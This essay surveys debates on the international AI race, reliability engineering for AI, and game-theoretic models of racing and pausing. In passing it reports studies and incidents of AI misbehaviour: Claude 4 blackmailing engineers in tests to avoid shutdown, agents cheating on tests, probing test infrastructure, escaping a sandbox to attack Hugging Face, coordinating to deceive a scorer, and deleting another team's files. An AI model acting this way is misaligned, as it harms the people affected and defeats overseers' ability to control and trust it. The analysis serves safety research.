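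Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, the political scientists whose work they draw on, are less hopeful about AI. Their paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) says AI falls in an arms control "dead zone". They would prefer leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI recognisably different from civilian AI.

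The scope of an agreement would depend largely on whether inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary commercial one. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not what its chips are training. If companies reach superintelligence by gradually improving the products they already sell, there may be no separate project to find. An agreement would then have to limit large training runs of every kind, which would mean giving up some useful products and giving inspectors much more access to ordinary businesses.

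It might also work only for a while. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. This objection is weaker against proposals that aim only to gain time, such as the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 (reported in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

Supporters of a treaty disagree about how to enforce it. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of war may be enough once leaders understand the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre "by airstrike", and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. His position makes sense for someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but someone who puts the risk at 5%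 would probably be more afraid of the airstrike than of the data centre. Researchers at MIRI have also studied ways to verify compliance with such an agreement.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, calls the contest a "suicide race" rather than an arms race. He wants both powers to keep building AI tools they can control, but not systems that nobody knows how to control. On this view, nuclear deterrence would still protect each country from conquest, and neither would need to build superintelligence to defend itself.

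### Relying on sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Any country that tried to dominate the others through superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on its data centres. Such deterrence wouldn't require a treaty, and it partly answers Ash, since rivals would act before the dangerous system existed instead of trying to retaliate afterwards.

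But acting early is difficult. A government can usually tell when a missile has hit it, but to stop a rival's AI project in time it would have to judge how close the research was to success. It might start a war over an ordinary product by acting too soon, or lose the ability to respond by waiting too long. Rendall and colleagues add that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They think either country might still take that risk if the other's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly.

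Katzke and Futerman count the prospect of attack among the main dangers of a race, while Hendrycks and his co-authors see it as a way to prevent a race. Both could be right, because the threat of attack might usually work as a deterrent but still be disastrous when it fails.

### Whether the winner gets the prize

Grace warns that AI itself may win the race. This is a particular problem for people who race because superintelligence would be so powerful, since anyone who lost control of a system that could defeat any army would be helpless against it. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is also more likely if the racers' premise is true. A short lead can bring military dominance only if AI improves extremely fast, which leaves very little time to check whether earlier control methods still work.

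Even a system that obeyed its owner could destroy the American democracy that the race was meant to protect. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this advantage would make a coup much easier, and that a democracy would find a rushed, secret project especially hard to supervise.

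These are strong arguments against assuming that the winner is safe, but they don't show that racing is always irrational. A government that is 90% confident of keeping control may prefer that gamble to a serious risk of defeat. The choice then depends on how much worse extinction is than living under a rival's permanent rule. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

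If fear of losing control helps hold an agreement together, progress on alignment could weaken it. A government that became 99% sure it could control superintelligence would have more reason to cheat, and its rivals would know that. The dangers of war and domestic tyranny would remain, but a confident government might discount them. Inspections may therefore need to become stricter as alignment improves.

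The belief that being first is decisive may also be wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country safely launch a first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks, while the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation in the real world. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that an attack that disabled most of an arsenal could still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. If this is right, a country can survive coming second and has less reason to race or to attack the country ahead. But its government has to believe this, because a mistaken fear of defeat could still start a race or a war.

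Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to win such a race, and warn that American talk of one could push it into racing. They recommend that countries share solutions to alignment, much as the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country can share these solutions without a treaty, but its rival must still be willing to take the time to use them.

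## The case that AI lacks the engineering that makes bridges and reactors safe

Sharing solutions to alignment, or agreeing to wait for them, helps only if somebody can find them. People who hold the third position think AI developers don't yet know how to make safe systems, even if they want to.

Byrnes (2026) makes the most detailed case in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* From 2015 to 2021 he worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor that had to work inside the sun's corona. He worked on early design studies and says he isn't really an expert on reliability, but he saw his colleagues' daily work and asks how much of it anyone could do for AGI.

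### What a bridge has and a frontier model doesn't

Reliability engineers start with a specification. For example, a bridge must not fall down, or sway by more than a stated amount under a stated load of traffic and wind. AI developers also write specifications. A commenter under Byrnes's essay points out that much of the safety work on current chatbots is writing a huge document on how the model should behave when somebody asks about bioweapons, medicine or whether it is conscious. But a rule about medical advice sets no measurable limit, and two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer breaks it.

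Engineers also need to know the conditions their design will face. A bridge designer can look up flood levels, temperatures and lorry weights, but a chatbot's developer can't look up everything users will type, and some users will try to break it. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude 4, its main model family in 2025, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests let the model act through software tools.

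The biggest gap is in predicting performance from components. Before ordering a steel beam, an engineer can use the steel's stiffness to calculate how far the beam will bend. Engineers can also estimate how often a system will fail from the failure rates of its parts. For example, if a cooling pump and its backup each fail to start once in 100 attempts, both fail about once in 10,000, provided nothing disables them together. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by an engineer from refining and chemicals, includes this method, probabilistic risk assessment, among reliability engineering's main tools. An AI model's components are billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can calculate from them how often the model will lie.

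Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, have tried to close this gap. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but that over the past year it has moved towards work that should help safety immediately or within about 18 months. Smith and colleagues (2025) describe a similar shift at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams have sensible reasons, and the shift doesn't mean they think full understanding is impossible, but two leading groups have moved away from work that might have given AI something like the beam theory engineers use to design bridges.

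Developers learn less from tests when they have no predictions to compare the results with. Byrnes stresses that good engineering tests produce lots of measurements to compare with the calculations. If a beam is calculated to bend 12 millimetres and it bends 15, the engineer learns that the calculation leaves something out, even though the beam held. A developer who finds that a model cheats in 4% of runs has no predicted figure to compare with that result. The measurement is also uncertain. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to flag cheating in a model's reasoning and actions, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

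AI is easier to test at full scale than a bridge or a reactor, but only in some situations. Developers can run the real model thousands of times in a simulated office, where a failed run does almost no harm. But they can't safely stage the situation that worries them most, in which a very capable system has a real opportunity to take power.

The last items on the list are disciplined assembly and a disciplined organisation. Bridge builders inspect the welds and keep records. Software engineers on a critical project check the code against the specification and the specification against what users need. This work depends on competent people who care about the result even when nobody is watching, and on close study of faults and near misses. Training a model has no step quite like welding, though developers can inspect the data. Byrnes thinks AI companies lack the ability, culture and time for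 this kind of work, and generally lack the desire too.

That criticism seems too harsh about near misses. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team has invested heavily in finding the root causes of bad behaviour, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. This work resembles accident investigation at a refinery, though refinery investigators would probably worry about the number of incidents.

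### The AI that founds companies

Byrnes thinks the first step, the specification, is hopeless for the most valuable kind of AI. Suppose someone owns an AI as capable as the most capable people and wants to make $250 billion with it. Jeff Bezos made about that much with his brain, so the owner could tell the AI to found a company as he did.

Nobody knows what an AI founder should be doing on a given day. In 1994 no one could have given Bezos a specification that covered Amazon's cloud computing business, because he and his employees hadn't invented it yet. The AI founder would likewise work on tasks nobody can currently imagine, judge its success by intuitions that a person would need years to acquire, and make decisions too fast for people to review. If the owner could write down the tasks and how to judge them in advance, there would be much less reason to pay for the AI.

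Investors back human founders without such a specification, relying on the law, audits and their power to sack a founder who goes wrong. These methods might also work for an AI founder that people could still sack, but Byrnes is worried about millions of AIs that could run the world without humans if they chose to.

He calls the practices of reliability engineering the bare minimum for getting something to work the first time in a very new situation. He thinks the specification would presumably have to describe the AI's motives or disposition instead of its actions, but admits he doesn't know how to write such a specification or test a system against it.

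### Why gradual testing may not be enough

One commenter suggested the more modest goal of making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, since car engineers don't have to solve every problem that cars cause for society. Byrnes replied that this was like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track. The car might be 99.99% reliable there and useless at high speed in cold rain. The problem is distribution shift, which occurs when the conditions in which a system is used differ from those in which engineers tested it.

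A developer that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because a system with a 0.1% failure rate would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time. But this holds only if later cases resemble the tests. Driving a car on a dry track, for example, reveals very little about how it will handle in rain, however many laps it completes. Engineers can still predict how it will handle if they understand tyres and water well enough to calculate it.

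Some of the gap between powerful AI and the engineering of bridges and reactors may be unavoidable. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. A test is safe only if the AI's attempt to go rogue would fail, so no safe test can include a dangerous input. Developers would have to learn enough from safe inputs to predict how the AI would behave on dangerous ones.

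Byrnes thinks that improving AI in small steps, as Achiam expects to happen, doesn't help. If you're worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing one with a tenth of the yield and then one with two tenths won't make the full-sized one safe. At some point AIs will go from being unable to take over to being able to, and every test before then will have been on AIs that couldn't.

The bomb analogy suits a fault that appears suddenly at some threshold, but not one like corrosion, which inspectors can watch as it grows. So far, AI has shown many faults of the visible kind. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports such behavior in cybersecurity tests. Developers are therefore getting warnings, which is some evidence for Achiam's side. But a system that could detect that it was too weak to win would have a reason to behave well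 until it was stronger, and that failure might give no warning.

### Space probes and reactors

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, develop the same worry in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's central prediction as loss of control by default. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of this, but their prediction is about AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). It is therefore partly a claim about the state of engineering, and better engineering could in principle make it out of date.

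On this view, superintelligence is like a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch, so a small mistake can be fatal. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software reported the thrusters' impulse in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds, which made them wrong by a factor of about 4.4. Engineers could have fixed this in minutes on the ground.

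They also compare AI with a nuclear reactor, in which things can go wrong fast, the margin is narrow and the process feeds itself. In a steady reactor, each fission leads on average to exactly one more. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come out late, typically by several seconds, and this delay gives operators and control rods time to act. Above about 1.0065 new fissions per fission, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and power can multiply many times within a second or so. AI that helps build better AI might also feed itself, but while reactor engineers know the size of their margin, nobody has a comparable number for AI.

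Both comparisons make a good case that a project with these features needs deep understanding in advance, but they don't show that AI has these features. Developers can usually switch off a bad model and train another, which is more like repairing a car than repairing a probe in space. The comparison with a probe applies only once a failure would leave nobody able to correct it, and NASA's record offers little evidence that such a point is coming. That record also includes successes, such as the sensor that Byrnes's colleagues built for the solar corona, which worked on its first real attempt even though they couldn't rehearse it there. But they had reliable physics to calculate with, and the sensor couldn't game its tests.

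### What written specifications already do

Today's models are the best evidence against giving up on specifications, because they mostly do what their developers' documents ask. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

Kutasov and colleagues tested how far good behaviour carries over from training to new situations. They mostly worked with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that couldn't have seen the tests in its original training data. Each test gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. They then gave copies of the model different extra training and measured how often each still misbehaved. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

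| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also gives its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the model learned by advising people in chats, yet it behaved better when it faced a temptation itself and had tools to act with. It also did best in a broader automated audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Since the constitution is a written specification, this result counts against Byrnes's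 view that people who write such documents are wasting their time.

Training directly on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on other kinds of audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Similarly, strengthening only the beams due for inspection would make the inspection a poor guide to whether a bridge is safe.

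So alignment training can carry over a long way, and developers are learning what helps, mainly by trial and error. Kutasov and colleagues expected the constitutional documents to work, and gave three reasons, but they had no way to calculate that the blackmail rate would be 19% rather than 40% or 2%. They call several of their other results surprising. In December 2026 Lindsey still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The gap between these tests and a system that could take over is also much larger than the gap between giving advice and resisting blackmail. Byrnes expects that the dangerous kind of AI will not be a language model, in which case even excellent results on Claude might not carry over to it.

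### Specifying only what must not happen

It may be enough to specify what an AI founder must not do, even if nobody can say what it should do. Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer at MIT, developed a method that works roughly this way, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. She treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback those controllers get. For each command, they ask whether it could cause harm if it came at the wrong time, lasted too long or never came. Finally, they look for ways this could happen and add constraints to prevent it.

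A commenter on Byrnes's essay gives the example of a device that lightning must not hit. The engineer only has to make sure the device is never outside in a thunderstorm, not describe everything it will do.

The method suits many problems with current AI agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. In Leveson's terms, the loss is the other team's work, and the dangerous command is deleting a file that somebody still needs. A suitable constraint is a storage system that blocks such commands, which works however strange the agent's plan is and doesn't require anyone to understand the agent.

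Byrnes isn't convinced that a list of prohibitions can make an AI safe. A clever AI that has to obey only the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. Requiring it to obey the spirit amounts to telling it "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to guarantee that it will comply.

An experiment by the security company Dreadnode offers evidence for both sides. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Models cheated 33.0% of the time with no warning, but only 8.5% of the time when given a list of forbidden methods and threatened with automatic failure. That is a big improvement for a paragraph of text, but four models cheated more after a warning, and cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

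Leveson's constraints don't have to rely on the AI's obedience, so this tests a weaker method. Troynikov, replying to Byrnes, similarly suggests that engineers limit things they can measure, such as the computing power and electricity an AI uses. But outside constraints have to hold. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from a sandbox that was supposed to keep them offline, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Engineers can learn from that and build a better sandbox. But the constraints are likely to be weakest against the systems that most need them, and an AI confined to a very tight sandbox couldn't do much of the work of founding a company.

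### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

Engineers often build dependable systems from parts they don't fully trust. A commenter with a background in large computer systems suggests doing the same with AI, because developers will have a whole data centre of AIs rather than a single AI chief executive to align. If 99.9% of them are aligned, the rest become a policing problem, and people have some experience of building reliable institutions out of unreliable people.

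If an AI checker misses 10% of harmful actions, three independent checkers all miss the same one only 0.1% of the time. But suppose half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share because they are copies of one model. Then 5% of harmful actions get past every copy, however many there are. As with the pump and its backup in the earlier example, the 0.1% figure holds only if nothing makes all the checkers fail together.

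Reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check, can also spread between AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In the July escape, according to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to deceive the scorer.

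Developers can still build in redundancy by using checkers from different companies, keeping agents from reading each other's work, or combining AI checkers with ordinary software that can't be persuaded. But these measures add expense and delay. Another commenter who has worked on large cloud systems says that beyond about 99.9%, each further step in reliability costs far more than the one before. The builder also has to give up some features and make changes more slowly, which is hard to accept when a rival is six weeks behind.

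### What a 0.8% cheating rate means

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests of leading models. In the cheating test of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, agents work on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, these cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Each of the 20 models tested is scored by the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. The estimates are rough; the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

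Even the best of these rates would be unacceptable for a bridge. At Astra's rate of 0.8%, 1,000 independent runs would include eight cases of cheating on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 99.97% (1 − 0.992^1000). To reduce the chance of any cheating in 1,000 runs to 1%, a developer would need a rate of about one in 100,000 per run, some 800 times lower than Astra's.

Most cheating does little harm, so 99.97% is not the chance of a catastrophe. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, which nobody has verified and an AI has sorted. It rates 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Severe means irreversible or critical harm, to somebody's project for example, which is far short of the end of the world. For a catastrophe to happen, an AI would also need the ability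 and opportunity to cause one, and safeguards would have to fail. Gray Swan's scenarios are also a selected set, and everyday work may offer more or fewer chances to cheat.

The assumption that runs are independent is also doubtful, given what Vaid found. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 runs in a batch might involve cheating or none might. The chance of any cheating in a batch would then be only 0.8%, but a batch with cheating would contain 1,000 cases instead of an average of eight. That could easily be worse for somebody worried about disasters.

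A low cheating rate also doesn't put an upper limit on the risk of catastrophe. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same, because it may do more damage and be harder to spot. Reactor engineers can estimate the yearly chance of a serious accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. AI developers know a few failure rates but not how those failures would combine to cause a catastrophe. The developer that wants three more months could probably use them to lower its cheating rate, but it would still have no good way to estimate how much safer that made the model.

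## Whether danger to the builder makes restraint pay when a rival presses on

A developer that can't measure its risk can still ask how large the risk would have to be before waiting made sense. Several researchers have built mathematical models of an AI race to answer this. In most of these models, a large enough danger makes it worth holding back as long as the rival does too. The models differ on what a developer should do if its rival keeps going, which is the case that tests the engineering framing.

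Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether restraint means building carefully or not building at all, and whether a second builder adds to the danger the first has already created.

### How large the danger must be for a pause to hold

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, has the simplest model. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If the first side to finish keeps control, it gets *W* and the other side gets −*W*. If it loses control, which happens with probability *q*, both sides lose *D*. When both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

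Suppose the rival holds back. A side that builds gets (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* on average, and a side that also holds back gets 0. Holding back is therefore better when *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, which is the same as

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's threshold of well over 50% would be right only if doom were less bad than victory is good. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

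The formula doesn't include the cost of losing to a rival, because nobody loses if both hold back. But that cost matters once a side doubts that its rival will hold back. If *p* is the probability that the rival does, restraint is better only if *p* is above (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a side must be 100% confident in its rival's restraint at a 10% risk of doom, 63% at a 15% risk and 44% at a 20% risk. So if the danger is just above the threshold, an agreement would need almost perfect verification.

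If the rival builds, a side that holds back gets −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, because it loses the race whenever the rival keeps control. If it builds too, its chances of winning and losing cancel out and it gets −*qD*. Building is therefore better by (1 − *q*)*W*, which is above zero unless doom is certain. Even at a 90% risk of doom, building is better by 0.1*W*.

This is because −*qD* appears in both results. The chance of doom is the same whether one side builds or both do, so the second builder gains a chance of winning without adding danger.

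### Whether a second builder adds danger

The model has this feature because the first superintelligence determines the final outcome. An aligned one makes sure that all later ones are aligned too, and nobody can build anything to stop a misaligned one.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the AI race to several cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates, when nobody knows whether a given horse contains treasure or enemy soldiers. A city that sees its neighbours doing this has learned very little about whether to pull in a horse of its own, because each horse is a separate danger.

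The LessWrong author agrees in a comment that pausing alone could be the better choice if the loser's AI could also cause doom. To extend the model to this case, let *h* be the chance that the second system causes doom when the first one hasn't. Joining the race adds (1 − *q*)*hD* to a side's expected losses and (1 − *q*)*W* to its expected gains, so holding back is better when *h* is above *W*/*D*. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is about 11%, slightly above the 10% needed for mutual restraint. A fairly small change in the assumptions therefore changes the best strategy from never holding back alone to doing so when a side's own system is about as dangerous as one that would justify a treaty.

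The better assumption depends on what the developers are building. Companies already run powerful models side by side, and one company's well-behaved model doesn't stop another's from escaping. In the earlier example of ten developers with independent 1% risks, each one adds nearly its full 1% to the total risk. But a superintelligence that could defeat any army could presumably also shut down a rival's project. So the belief that the winner takes everything, which makes people most eager to race, also implies that joining the race adds little danger.

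*h* could also be low when two developers use similar methods, since the second system is probably safe if the first turns out to be safe. Separate builders add the most danger when their systems would fail for different reasons.

### Careful building against a careless rival

Short of refusing to build, a team can show restraint by building more carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who finishes first more than differences in safety level do.

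A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At full enmity (*e* = 1), another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers cutting it by a tiny amount ε:

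- Its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* to it if the system works, which happens with probability *s*, so it gains *se*ε/μ.
- It would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

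With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, *s* is one half and the risk of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls by half, *s* rises to 1 and the risk disappears, even though the teams have made no agreement. This result depends on neither team knowing its own capability or its rival's. If each team knows only its own, the risk is 67% at full enmity and 56% at half enmity. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 67% at full enmity and 42% at half enmity.

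When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how many precautions it can take. If it takes too many, the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer. The leader therefore sets *s* at its lead divided by *e*, so it takes almost no precautions when the two teams are nearly level.

*Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that rivals may also learn that they are far apart, and then compete less. In that analysis, public information is more dangerous than private information only if cutting corners strongly affects who wins. This matters for inspectors checking an AI agreement, because evidence that a rival is complying helps in a stag hunt, but evidence that it is close behind may make the leader less careful.

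The same model also gives a team's best response to a rival that takes no precautions. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, a team with safety level *s* beats such a rival with probability (1 − *s*)²/2. Its average payoff is *s*(1 − *s*)²/2, which is highest at *s* = 1/3. The team shouldn't copy its reckless rival, because winning is worth nothing if the system then causes a disaster. Against a perfectly careful rival, though, its best safety level would be about 0.82. Some care is therefore in the team's own interest whatever the rival does, as the engineering framing would suggest, but more than half of the care it would take against a careful rival depends on that rival's behavior.

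### What a pause means in the moratorium model

At full enmity, Armstrong and colleagues treat a disaster as no worse than defeat, which seems wrong for human extinction. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let it be much worse. They study two states that can either race, with a safety level of 0.85, or "pause", with a safety level of 1. The 15% risk from racing is their estimate from surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. (Here *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1.)

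Racing gives a state a head start, whose value depends on a parameter σ. If the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, the head start is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, and a state that races against one that pauses has odds of e^1.5 to 1 (about 4.5 to 1) of winning. This gives the following results:

| Rival's choice | Own choice | Chance of a safe victory | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 0% |
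| Pause | Race | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Race | Pause | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Race | Race | 42.5% | 15% |

With *W* = 1, a safe defeat is worth nothing, so a state only has to compare the last two columns. Against a rival that pauses, racing raises its chance of a safe victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points, so pausing is better if catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Against a rival that races, pausing lowers the chance of a safe victory by about 24.3 points and the chance of catastrophe by only about 2.7 points, so pausing is better only if catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as victory is good.

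Between these two thresholds, the states are in what Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world, a stag hunt. Above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where each state pauses whatever the other does. Extinction could easily be nine times as bad as victory is good, so this seems to strongly support unilateral restraint.

The state that "pauses" against a racing rival is still building superintelligence, but with complete safety. It wins 18% of the time, which makes the world slightly safer. If it really stopped, it would have no chance of winning, and the rival's system would carry the full 15% risk. Compared with racing, stopping would lower the state's chance of a safe victory by 42.5 points without removing any danger, so it would never be worthwhile, however bad the catastrophe. The 8.9 figure therefore supports building carefully while a rival races, but not abstaining.

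The 1.6 figure has the same problem, because one of the two states still builds superintelligence when both "pause", whereas in a real moratorium nobody would. Suppose each state values a moratorium at 0.5, halfway between safe victory and safe defeat, and that a state which breaks it is sure to win. Breaking the moratorium is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so keeping it is better if *C* is above about 2.3. The LessWrong model, put on the same scale, gives the same threshold for a 15% risk. The case for mutual abstention therefore still holds, but with a higher threshold.

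Doubling σ to 0.2 also lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but it works more like luck in their equations, because someone always wins. When luck matters more, haste does less to decide the winner, so a builder gives up less by holding back.

A lead also makes careful building easier, but only for the state that has it. Suppose one state is ahead by 0.2 on the model's capability scale, more than the 0.15 gained by racing, and catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader does better by building carefully whatever its rival does, since it still wins 62% of the time against a rival that races. The trailing state does better by racing. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion. It fits Aschenbrenner's view that a country with a long lead can use some of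 it for safety, but the careful leader still loses to a racing rival 38% of the time.

Roussel and colleagues don't say that any country has crossed these thresholds. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven says current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

### When the most reckless builder sets the risk

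Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about careful building. His players all develop the same technology and choose how tightly to restrict it. Looser limits make the technology more powerful against rivals, but beyond some unknown level it kills everyone. His example is the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, where the danger depends on the biggest bomb anyone sets off.

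In that case, a player that is stricter than the most reckless one lowers its chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it loosens its limits to match. All the players end up with the same limits, which depend only on the player that wants the prize most. If one of five companies were eager and the other four cautious, all five would act as if they were eager.

Two rivals can run a large risk of catastrophe even for a small prize. Suppose winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. The outcome depends on α, which measures how strongly the contest favours the more powerful technology. At α = 3, a player whose technology is 10% more powerful wins 57% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is about 7%. At α = 30, the same advantage wins 95% of the time, and the risk is about 42%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, each player at α = 30 gains about 0.03 on average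 from the prize and loses about 0.42 from the risk of catastrophe. Both would be far better off under strict limits, but neither can bring those limits about alone.

These are also the least risky equilibria. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because if every player has dropped all its limits, no player gains by restoring its own.

As in the LessWrong model, a second builder adds no danger here unless it goes further than the first. This assumption makes sense for igniting the atmosphere, because a bomb of a given size either does it or doesn't. It is less convincing for AI, because two systems with the same freedom to act can have different faults, and each may have its own chance of escaping. A company that tightened the limits on its system would then remove some danger even if a rival didn't, and might have a selfish reason to tighten them.

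### Two rivals or many

Polborn also disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about how the number of competitors affects the risk of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' no-information case, with μ = 1 and full enmity, *s* = μ/(*en*) gives a risk that rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five and 90% with ten. In Polborn's example with α = 30, the risk is highest with two players, at 42%, and falls to 32% with five and 21% with ten.

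The difference comes from who bears the harm from carelessness. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's system matters, so a team's own lack of precautions hurts it only if it wins. With more teams, it wins less often and has less reason to be careful, but a small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

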